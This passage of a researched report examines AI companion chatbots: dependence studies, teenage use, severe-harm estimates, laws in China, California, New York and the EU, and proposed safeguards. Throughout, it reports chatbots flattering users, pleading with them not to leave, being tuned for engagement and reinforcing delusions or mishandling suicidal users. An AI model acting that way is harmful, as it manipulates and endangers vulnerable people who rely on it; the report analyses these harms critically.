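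Few of these young adults used chatbots mainly for comfort. On a five-point scale, the typical self-described dependent user gave the highest rating to using chatbots to make life easier, but only a 2 to using them to manage feelings. Many existing questionnaires draw on addiction research, so they may miss people who rely on a chatbot the way others rely on a calculator. But these users may not have a clinical problem, in which case the questionnaires are accurate. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, and they recruited partly through a newsletter for its interns, who may use chatbots for work more than most people their age.

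Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition, but the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is a useful standard. It requires impaired control, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, typically for a year. Critics argue that there is too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives. "Addiction" seems a fair description of someone who repeatedly tries to quit and loses sleep or a job, and rejecting the word altogether could leave such people without help. It doesn't seem to fit someone who uses ChatGPT for every email, and using it that broadly would turn ordinary habits into illnesses. It also fits delusional spirals poorly, since a person who believes they have made a great discovery may not want to stop.

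Nguyen and colleagues distinguish how people rely on an AI companion from what happens to them. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other support or reduces the person's autonomy. Five people read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but evidence of harm, such as withdrawing from other people, in only 12 (10.5%).

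Most conversations with signs of overreliance therefore contained no visible harm. A company that intervened at every such sign would often interrupt people who were fine, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to repeated and combined signs. But transcripts can miss harm the user never mentions. Half of the participants whose chats had usable dates donated histories covering only a couple of hours or less. The researchers also removed conversations that were only role-play, so they probably missed many people like Shen's escapist users.

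Some harm occurs only when a companion disappears. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it closed. For such users, a safeguard that suddenly cut off access could cause some of the distress it was meant to prevent.

### Teenagers

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI for company vary fourfold, depending on the survey question. The table combines survey results that Moore and Nguyen cite.

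| Survey measure | Share of US teenagers |
|---|---|
| Regularly use AI for companionship | 52% |
| They or someone they know had an AI companion in the past year | 42% |
| Use chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
| Use generative AI for emotional support | 13% |
| Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |

The 42% figure is especially easy to misread, because a group of friends could all answer yes if just one of them has a companion. The lower figures are better estimates of how many teenagers confide in a chatbot. They are close to the 10% of adults who use chatbots for emotional support or advice, so teenagers are not much more likely than adults to use chatbots this way.

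Teenagers may still be more vulnerable. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of posts by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds on Character.AI's Reddit forum, which found that they were increasingly likely to become overly attached. But researchers have little direct evidence comparing teenagers' risk with adults'. The major trials described earlier enrolled adults, as did Nguyen's study. Several suits against OpenAI also concern adults, and only four participants in Moore's study gave their ages, which were between 30 and 55. The deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Mathias Habib are strong reasons for caution with minors, but they don't show that adults are safe.

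### Loneliness, illness and heavy use

Drawing on earlier research, Shen and colleagues list loneliness, social anxiety, depression, low self-esteem and attachment anxiety among the risk factors for problematic chatbot use. People with attachment anxiety worry about rejection and need frequent reassurance, which a companion chatbot can supply at any hour. These associations could arise because lonely or anxious people turn to chatbots, because chatbots make people lonelier or more anxious, or both.

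The experiments described earlier suggest that both may happen, since chatting with an AI companion briefly relieved loneliness, and two weeks without AI also reduced it slightly. No study has yet followed the same people from early relief to a later loss of human contact.

Some people rely on chatbots because they lack other help. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues described losing a therapist when they moved or changed jobs, and not wanting to burden their friends. For most of them, the chatbot filled a gap instead of replacing a person. Many recognised the risks but kept using it because they saw no better option.

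Existing mental illness probably raises the risk of delusions, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce a false belief instead of challenging it. But Moore's team had access to few formal diagnoses, so it could not check this. Companies can point to a user's earlier illness, as OpenAI did in its reply to the Raines, but a chatbot can still make an existing illness worse. The Habib family's lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental illness. If so, screening out people with a diagnosis would not have protected him.

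Chatbots also don't necessarily harm people who have a diagnosis. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. A product designed and tested for treatment may have very different effects from a general-purpose assistant or a companion app.

Heavy use is easier for a company to observe than loneliness or illness. Moore's participants averaged more than 20,000 messages each, counting both sides of the conversation, and heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial finished lonelier and more dependent. But heavy use is an imperfect warning sign, since many heavy users are fine, and Mathias Habib's father says his son's outlook changed after "a few conversations" over three months.

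### How common is severe harm?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people chatbots have seriously harmed. The closest company figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates drew on clinicians' reviews, according to Particle News.

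These figures count ChatGPT users who were in crisis, whatever the cause. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are already ill or suicidal. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in 100 of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would have harmed 5,600 people, but the true share is unknown. It may also have persuaded some people to seek help.

Moore and colleagues cite a much smaller number from a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review probably missed some cases, because it could find only those in which a patient mentioned a chatbot and a psychiatrist wrote it down. Because it counted possible harm, it may also have included patients who would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

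## What do laws and regulators require?

Governments have begun regulating AI companions without a reliable count of the people chatbots have harmed. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, California's on 1 January 2026 and China's on 15 July 2026. The European Union has no law specifically on companions, but parts of its AI Act apply to them. Most of these rules concern what a company tells its users or does in a crisis. China's go furthest towards restricting design that makes people dependent, but even they don't forbid companies to train chatbots to keep people talking.

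| | China | California (SB 243) | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | Always | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At the start of a chat and every three hours | Unless it is obvious |
| Crisis | Intervene and call an emergency contact | Refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services | No specific rule |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Break reminders, limits on sexual content | No special rules | Ban on harmful exploitation of age |
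| Time | Reminder every two hours | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No rule beyond the repeated AI notice | No rule |
| Manipulation and dependence | Banned | No rule | No rule | Manipulation banned if significant harm is likely |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies California's law as the first law on AI companions with protections tailored to minors. In September 2026, the state added a stricter law for children, SB 1119. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes Connecticut's SB 5 as focused on protecting minors.

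### Telling users it is an AI

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Someone who subscribes to an app advertised as an AI companion probably wouldn't, so the company may not have to notify adult subscribers. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, has a similar exception when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. New York requires the notice regardless of what the user believes.

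The exceptions make some sense, because a label can't correct users who already know they are talking to software. China takes nearly the opposite approach. Its measures (translated in full into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) require companies to tell all users that they are talking to software, and to show a further pop-up to users with signs of excessive dependence, most of whom probably know already.

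Companies don't have to explain in any of these notices how they chose the chatbot's replies. A user can therefore learn that a companion is an AI without learning whether the company selects replies that keep people talking, as Chai did in its experiments.

### Responding to a crisis

In California, a company can't let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made.

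The number of referrals doesn't measure how well the protocol works. It could rise because detection improved or because more users were in distress, and it excludes every failure to respond, such as those in the chat logs of delusional spirals.

China requires companies to ask users for details such as their age and an emergency contact. If a user shows clear signs of attempting suicide, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the company must step in and call that contact or the user's guardian. The call could help someone who would ignore a hotline number, though it may discourage people from confiding in the chatbot if they don't want their family to know.

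California now has a version of this rule for children. SB 1119 requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, which is named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026.

### Children and time limits

SB 243 gives extra protection to users a company knows are minors, but it doesn't require companies to ask users' ages. China requires companies to take effective steps to identify minors. Companies there may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other human-like service. They must also provide a mode for minors with optional time limits, and let parents block characters and restrict spending.

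Hours after signing SB 243 in October 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). No developer can guarantee everything a language model will write, so the bill could have effectively banned companions for children. SB 1119 instead requires companies to assess the risks before release and limit how children use the product.

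The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in late June. By default, the bill would limit children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day in total. Companies would have to delete each conversation within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember it, and they would have until 1 July 2027 to comply. Legislators could have changed these details before the final vote, but Lecher confirms that the signed law limits minors' time.

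Limits of this size would affect ordinary users, while the reminders in the earlier laws mostly would not. Character.AI users reportedly average 75 minutes a day, which is enough to reach a one-hour limit in a single conversation but too short to trigger China's two-hour reminder or California's three-hour one. Both reminders depend on continuous use, so someone who chats for five hours a day in half-hour sessions would never see either. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents China's reminder as a duty towards users who seem dependent, but Article 18 of the measures applies it to everyone.

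A federal bill would go further than the state laws. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

### Which rules reach engagement?

A company could comply with SB 243 and New York's law even if its companion begged adults not to leave. Under China's Article 19, by contrast, the company must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. That seems to forbid both curiosity hooks ("one more thing") and cruder pleas. But the article refers to requests made through on-screen controls, voice commands and keywords, so a company might argue that "gtg" is an ordinary message, not a request to end the service.

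Two other articles concern the company's aims and its product's effects. Article 10 forbids a company from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of its service. A company that selects replies by predicted engagement could answer that its goal is engagement, which the article doesn't mention. Article 8 bans excessively pleasing users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. On a strict reading, a regulator would have to prove all three. Damage to relationships would be hard to prove, since even Kirk's month-long trial found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on social health.

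The regulator has ways to investigate. Companies must submit a safety assessment when they launch a human-like service or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and the assessment must cover how long people use the product. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which Character.AI earned in roughly four hours during its best month. The regulator can also halt new registrations or close the service, which is a much greater threat.

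The June version of SB 1119 came closer to regulating engagement itself. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It would have required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, meaning flattery likely to substantially impair a child's autonomy or choices. Companies would also have had to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, urging children to return often or claiming to be sentient.

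The words "or effect" cover flattery that nobody intended, which training can produce, as it did in the GPT-4o update. But a company could argue that its flattery mainly made users happy and did little to increase use. An auditor would need the company's own A/B tests to settle that. The June version required annual independent audits, though it protected only children.

The AI Act protects adults too. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Keeping someone in a chat for another minute and a half doesn't meet this threshold of harm, although talking a suicidal user out of seeking help could. Article 5 also bans harmfully exploiting vulnerabilities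 due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

The European Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law against dark patterns and addictive design that is not yet in force. Its effect on chatbots would depend partly on whether it covers what they write as well as buttons and menus. California's existing definition of a dark pattern, for example, refers to a "user interface", which fits a hidden cancel button better than a message that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

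### Enforcement under general consumer law

US regulators can also act against engagement design without a chatbot law. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry could provide evidence for later cases, but it doesn't require any company to change its product.

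Mills reports that in January 2025 three organisations sent the FTC a 67-page complaint accusing Luka, the maker of Replika, of fake testimonials and manipulative selling. Such a complaint is only an accusation and differs from a case brought by the agency itself.

State attorneys general may be a greater threat to companies than SB 243, which lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Forty-two attorneys general wrote to major AI developers that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns", according to the Assembly committee. This is their legal view and not a court ruling. In 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children, according to the Associated Press. The case concerned social media and ended without a ruling, so it sets no precedent for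 chatbots, but the amount gives companies a stronger reason to reconsider addictive design than SB 243 does.

### Early effects in China

China's largest technology companies appear to have responded to the new rules by removing features. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, both general-purpose assistants, had let users create characters with their own personalities. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that both companies announced in early July that they would take these characters offline by 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", but given the timing, the rules were probably the reason.

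People used the removed characters to practise languages and write stories as well as for companionship, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). ByteDance stayed in the companion business. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, so ByteDance may have wanted to keep its main product from falling under rules written for a much smaller one.

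Some users grieved the loss of their chatbot partners. Li, a 24-year-old student interviewed in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), had talked to her Doubao character for more than five hours a day. She said the character had pulled her out of self-doubt, and she experienced the shutdown as a breakup.

Another user, Chen, had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The character made her cling to the past, which is the kind of dependence the rules aim to prevent. But when Doubao removed it, she paid to create another on a different service. Two interviews can't show how most users reacted, but Chen's case shows that a dependent user who loses one product can switch to another and remain just as dependent.

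A Chinese law dean predicts in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) that the rules will encourage companies to stop maximising engagement. The early changes don't yet support this, because the companies withdrew or moved their characters rather than redesigning them to hold less of users' attention.

### Which agents count as companions?

California's SB 243 covers an AI system that gives human-like replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a product can do, ChatGPT probably qualifies even though OpenAI sells it for general use. The law exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else. Before Newsom signed it, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. chatbot bill may make AI assistants into liabilities* warned that the law might also cover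 study bots that encourage students.

New York's definition gives the maker of an assistant more room to argue that the law doesn't cover its product. The definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past chats, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A company could say that it designed its assistant to answer questions, and that users who treat it as a friend do so on their own initiative.

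China exempts question-answering services and work assistants unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The same assistant could therefore be exempt when it corrects a spreadsheet but covered when someone confides in it every night. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft's main uncertainty as whether the rules would cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final exemptions narrow the scope but don't settle how to treat an assistant used both ways. 董 和 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose a general definition followed by a list of examples. They also want the rules to consider users' mental state, because age alone is a crude measure of vulnerability.

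California exempts game characters that talk only about their game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct. A shopkeeper who sells swords would lose the exemption if it could also discuss players' marital problems. Li's companion was based on a character from the game *Genshin Impact*, but it ran in a chatbot app, so the exemption wouldn't apply. China has no exemption for games, and Inven Global's *China Announces Total Ban on 'Emotional Exchange' with AI* lists smart game characters among the services covered. The headline is wrong about a total ban, because adults may still use companions.

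An AR museum guide that doesn't remember visitors probably falls outside both laws. If it remembered them and asked about their week, it could count as a companion, whatever the museum called it. Having a body doesn't by itself determine whether these laws apply, though China is preparing separate rules for digital virtual humans (Han Kun, 2026).

The companion laws would not cover the virtual couple in Rosenberg's coffeehouse example, because the man watching never talks to them. Article 50's duty to disclose an AI conversation might not apply either, for the same reason. Ordinary rules against disguised advertising seem a better fit.

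### Who controls the conversations?

In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over its companion chatbot, Replika. The fine equaled the cost of about 70,000 annual subscriptions at $79.99 each. According to Mills, the authority found inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' emotional data, and a lack of transparency about how Luka used that data. A companion that remembers its users depends on personal data, so limits on that data can also limit how closely it adapts to them, even though data protection law doesn't forbid companies to seek engagement.

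In October 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on how a buyer of Character.AI, which is in bankruptcy, must treat its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the model contract the company filed on 5 November includes none of them. The contract transfers the assets "as is" and doesn't cover how the buyer must handle users' conversations. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court order approving the sale.

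The judge had indicated that the states' objections to the bidding rules would fail, but the court has not yet approved the sales. Character.AI has promised to withhold data collected from under-18 accounts, but that promise doesn't cover adults, who may have told a character things they would never agree to sell.

SB 243 has no rule on selling users' conversations. China's Article 16 forbids companies from giving these conversations to a third party without the user's explicit consent, unless another law allows it. Companies also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from the conversations. The June version of SB 1119 would have banned selling children's personal information or using it to target advertising.

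### Objections to the rules

Industry groups mainly object to the cost of compliance. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called SB 1119 too prescriptive, TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network said it would burden start-ups disproportionately. OpenAI's support for the law is some evidence that large companies can comply with it, but not that start-ups can, since they have fewer people to write risk assessments. Rules could exempt small services from some paperwork while still requiring them to let users leave and to respond to suicidal messages. China's user thresholds don't provide this kind of exemption, because even a new service must complete an assessment.

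The free-speech objection is stronger against bans on flattery than against labels. Banning certain replies requires officials to judge what a chatbot writes, while a label only adds a fact. One trial judge ruled against Character.AI's First Amendment defence early in Megan Garcia's case, but that ruling doesn't settle the question. Users also have an interest in choosing what they read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that California's social media law, which is separate from its chatbot law, would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The same argument would apply to a complete ban on companion chatbots for minors.

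China's measures show that rules against manipulation can also restrict political speech. The article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids content that conflicts with "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism". A regulator with the power to shut down a manipulative companion could use the same power against a politically inconvenient one. Legislators can reduce this risk by regulating conduct that doesn't depend on the ideas in a conversation, such as blocking users from leaving, disguising an advertisement or selling the transcript.

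Rules can also hurt the people they are meant to help. Mills reports that when Replika restricted its romantic features in 2023 under pressure from regulators, users grieved for companions that had changed overnight. Chen Yu, a doctoral researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let users save memories, move their characters and mourn them. China already requires companies to let users copy their chats and, when possible, to give notice before a service closes. But it sets no minimum notice period, and Qwen gave users less than a week's notice before disabling the characters they had made.

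## Should agents be made less human-like, and which safeguards work?

China's rules led companies to remove whole characters. A developer can also keep a character but make it less human, for example by removing its claimed childhood or its pleas for users to stay. Whether this is worth doing depends on which features cause harm and what users would lose without them.

### The case for removing human-like features

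*Chatbots Are Not People*, by the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, makes the broadest case for curbing human-like design. It argues that such design deceives people even when a label tells them they are using software, because fluent conversation with moods and opinions suggests a mind. Companies already pay contractors to help train models not to use abusive language, so they could also train models not to express emotions. The group lists other features companies could remove, including the word "I", "um" and "uh", realistic voices, avatars, opinions and personal anecdotes.

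The point about abusive language is a good argument against the idea that human-likeness is unavoidable. But the list mixes false claims, such as a chatbot's anecdote about its childhood, with the phrase "I think", which can usefully signal doubt. Without that phrase, a chatbot might seem more certain than it should.

The charge of deception is also weaker for people who choose a companion app, since many know they are using software. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* quotes a Replika user who knew it was an app and wrote that it "does genuinely make me happy". Such a user may become too attached without mistaking the app for a person.

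Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind list 19 human-like features, from personal pronouns to claims such as "I feel lonely when you're not around". They want developers to weigh each feature's benefits against the likelihood and severity of harm, and to consider ruling out features that could do especially severe harm. They don't say which features those are, but claims of loneliness seem a good candidate because they make leaving harder and do little for the user.

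Developers could also keep a feature and limit its effects. If a friendly manner leads people to overshare, Akbulut and her co-authors suggest stronger privacy protection. For over-reliance, they suggest a short delay before the chatbot shows its advice, so that people think for themselves first. But this approach leaves the company to weigh a feature's benefits against its harms, and they acknowledge that developers may want human-like features because they keep users engaged and emotionally reliant.

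### Warnings, ratings and personal choice

In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, ask people to stop writing about AI as if it learns, thinks or decides. They argue that such language is inaccurate and helps large companies control the debate about regulation. This is reasonable advice for journalists and lawmakers, but it doesn't change what a chatbot writes to a lonely user.

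Peter and colleagues want the law to require disclosure but don't think it is enough. They expect such warnings to fail because the systems themselves behave like people. They propose a test of human-likeness. Companies would have to publish their systems' ratings, and legislators could set limits for different ages and uses.

AnthroBench could supply part of such a test, but a single rating could mislead. In Kirk's month-long trial, people became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, which a limit on only the most human-like models would have allowed.

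Others would adapt the agent to the person and the situation. A single standard would probably not suit both someone practising for a job interview and someone grieving. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues let people adjust a chatbot's personality, but warn that human-like qualities can foster misplaced trust. Letting people choose doesn't solve that problem, since most people who tried three unlabelled versions of a chatbot in Ibrahim's experiment chose the sycophantic one.

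### The case for companions

The best argument for keeping human-like companions is that some people have nobody else. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a meta-analysis of 70 studies in which social isolation, loneliness and living alone each predicted a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death. Doctors who diagnose loneliness can't supply the friends a patient lacks. A therapist interviewed in TechRadar's *'No wonder people are turning to it'* made a similar argument against banning companions.

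These figures show that loneliness is a serious problem, but they aren't evidence that chatbots solve it. The trials described earlier found that people felt less lonely right after a chat, but found little evidence that the relief lasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports research suggesting that the lonely people this argument is meant to protect may be among those at risk of becoming lonelier.

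Even brief relief is a reason not to remove warmth from every chatbot. The case is stronger for removing false claims that the chatbot needs the user and tactics that make it hard for the user to leave.

### Reminders that the agent is not human

New York requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo oppose relying on such reminders. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot is not human, and that some confide in it for that reason. Reminding them could encourage them to disclose more, which tends to strengthen attachment.

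They also argue that a reminder could make isolated people feel more alone. A participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". This participant already knew the companion was an AI, so a reminder would have added no information and might have prompted the same thought more often. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite one young person's final message, which can't show that a reminder would have that effect.

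The paper isn't a trial, so the size of any harm is unknown. Reminders may still make people harder to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as AI-generated, although in Cheng's experiments such a label did not weaken the effect of flattery. A useful trial would compare no reminders, reminders on a fixed schedule and reminders that pause when a user is distressed, and measure loneliness and dependence in each group.

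### Breaks and session limits

In August 2025 OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). In its example pop-up, OpenAI asks whether it is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is labelled as a way to end the chat. OpenAI gave no figures on how many people stopped chatting after seeing a reminder.

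The timing of such prompts probably matters. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted 20 desk workers to take healthy breaks. Eight complained that prompts came during meetings or while they were concentrating, but they didn't object to the prompts themselves. The pet looked sad when a user skipped a break, which one participant said made a ten-minute delay "feel like a penalty". The pet encouraged breaks from work, not from a chatbot, but a chatbot companion that looked hurt when its user took a break could cause similar guilt. A plain notice outside the conversation avoids this.

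A firm limit is harder to ignore, and it also reduces users' exposure to safeguard failures in long conversations. In 2025 OpenAI listed long conversations among the situations in which its safeguards could fall short. It later estimated that its newer models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm or suicide. A limit could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, but a company could let the user finish such a conversation and apply the limit to the next one.

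### Claimed feelings and goodbyes

Removing an agent's claims about its own feelings would make it more honest, but could also make it less supportive. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a chatbot. Their stress fell most when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something about itself, and less when it did only one. In a three-week study, a chatbot's disclosures also led people to disclose more and to feel closer to it.

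A chatbot that only validated people's feelings would therefore provide less relief. The loss may not last, since relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to emotional health after a month in Kirk's trial. Fewer disclosures from users could also be an advantage when a company stores what they write.

Developers could train the agent to reply to a goodbye without asking a question or claiming to need the user, then repeat the farewell audit after every update. Users would lose almost nothing, the company would lose a minute or two of chat, and Flourish managed without these tactics. An exception for urgent safety messages would be sensible if the agent gives the whole message at once.

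### Age limits

Character.AI banned open-ended chats between under-18s and its characters. OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The company also encourages teenagers to take breaks and to talk to parents, teachers or other trusted people.

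In August 2026 OpenAI published test results for under-18s for the first time. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, 92.1% of replies from its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, met the company's standard, compared with 93.7% for the previous model. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant. The test assesses only the model's replies, so it does not show how using the model affects teenagers.

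A ban for under-18s is easier to check than a standard for replies, but it also removes harmless uses such as writing stories. Both require knowing users' ages. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, treats human-likeness as something designers can reduce to lower the risk to adolescents, alongside non-negotiable guardrails. An agent that helps with homework without claiming friendship would still give teenagers the practical benefits, and mistakes about age would matter less.

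### Referral to people

OpenAI has published before-and-after figures for how ChatGPT handles emotional reliance, which it defines as attachment that may come at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, made with the help of more than 170 clinicians, that trained the model to encourage contact with other people. The table combines those figures with others from the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and a later test of OpenAI's voice models.

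| Test of replies about emotional reliance | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of hard conversations | GPT-5, August and October 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August and October 2025 | About 80% fewer faulty replies |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard conversations | GPT-4o and October's GPT-5 | 42% fewer faulty replies |
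| Automated grading of voice replies to invented prompts | Older voice mode and GPT-Live-1 | Acceptable replies rose from 72% to 91% |

The first row amounts to a 95% drop in faulty replies, more than twice the drop that clinicians found. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI considered worse on emotional reliance than the original GPT-5, so they should have found the larger drop.

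The gap may arise partly because the automated grader checks responses against OpenAI's policy, which also guided the training. OpenAI also built the automated test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any different model would have scored better. The clinicians' figure therefore seems the safer estimate, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's model answer to a user who says they prefer talking to AI shows how hard it is to write a good reply. The chatbot says it can add to what other people give the user but not replace it. However, it also claims a feeling, saying it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me", and invites another message by asking what makes these conversations easier.

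These improvements also need checking with each new model. In longer simulated conversations about emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered the two rates comparable. On self-harm, the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying its online experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies in either area.

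These tests count a reply as a success if it recommends calling a friend, whether or not the user does. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened attachment, so it had enough users to run a follow-up study. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. That could help people who have someone to name, but not the most isolated.

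Safeguards like these need not make ordinary chats worse. OpenAI also tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them.

### Training for long-term approval

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In August 2025 it added that "our goal isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success, but it reported no measurements of long-term usefulness.

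Long-term approval should be a better target than a thumbs-up, but it isn't the same as long-term benefit. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may rate it highly, return every day and renew their subscription. A company would have to ask about the rest of that person's life to find out whether the chatbot benefits them.

Long-term feedback also arrives late. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May, June and August 2026, so ratings collected after six months would apply to a model the company had already replaced. OpenAI could train a scoring model to predict long-term outcomes from early conversations, but those predictions might be wrong for a new model that behaves differently.

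### When a persona changes or disappears

A safeguard can cause distress if it changes a character that people love. Akbulut and colleagues report that Replika users said they felt "heartbroken" when their once-warm companions turned dismissive after a safety change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a newer study in which some users grieved when a companion's personality was updated. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found similar grief among Character.AI users who lost access to a favourite chatbot.

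The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI first replaced in August 2025, then brought back for paying users after complaints. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the #Keep4o protest. Some users had built the model into their work, while others saw it as a companion and felt betrayed by its removal. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, about 27% of the 1,482 posts showed emotional attachment, but the collective protest arose mainly because OpenAI had forced the change on users. The posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they are weak evidence about the average user.

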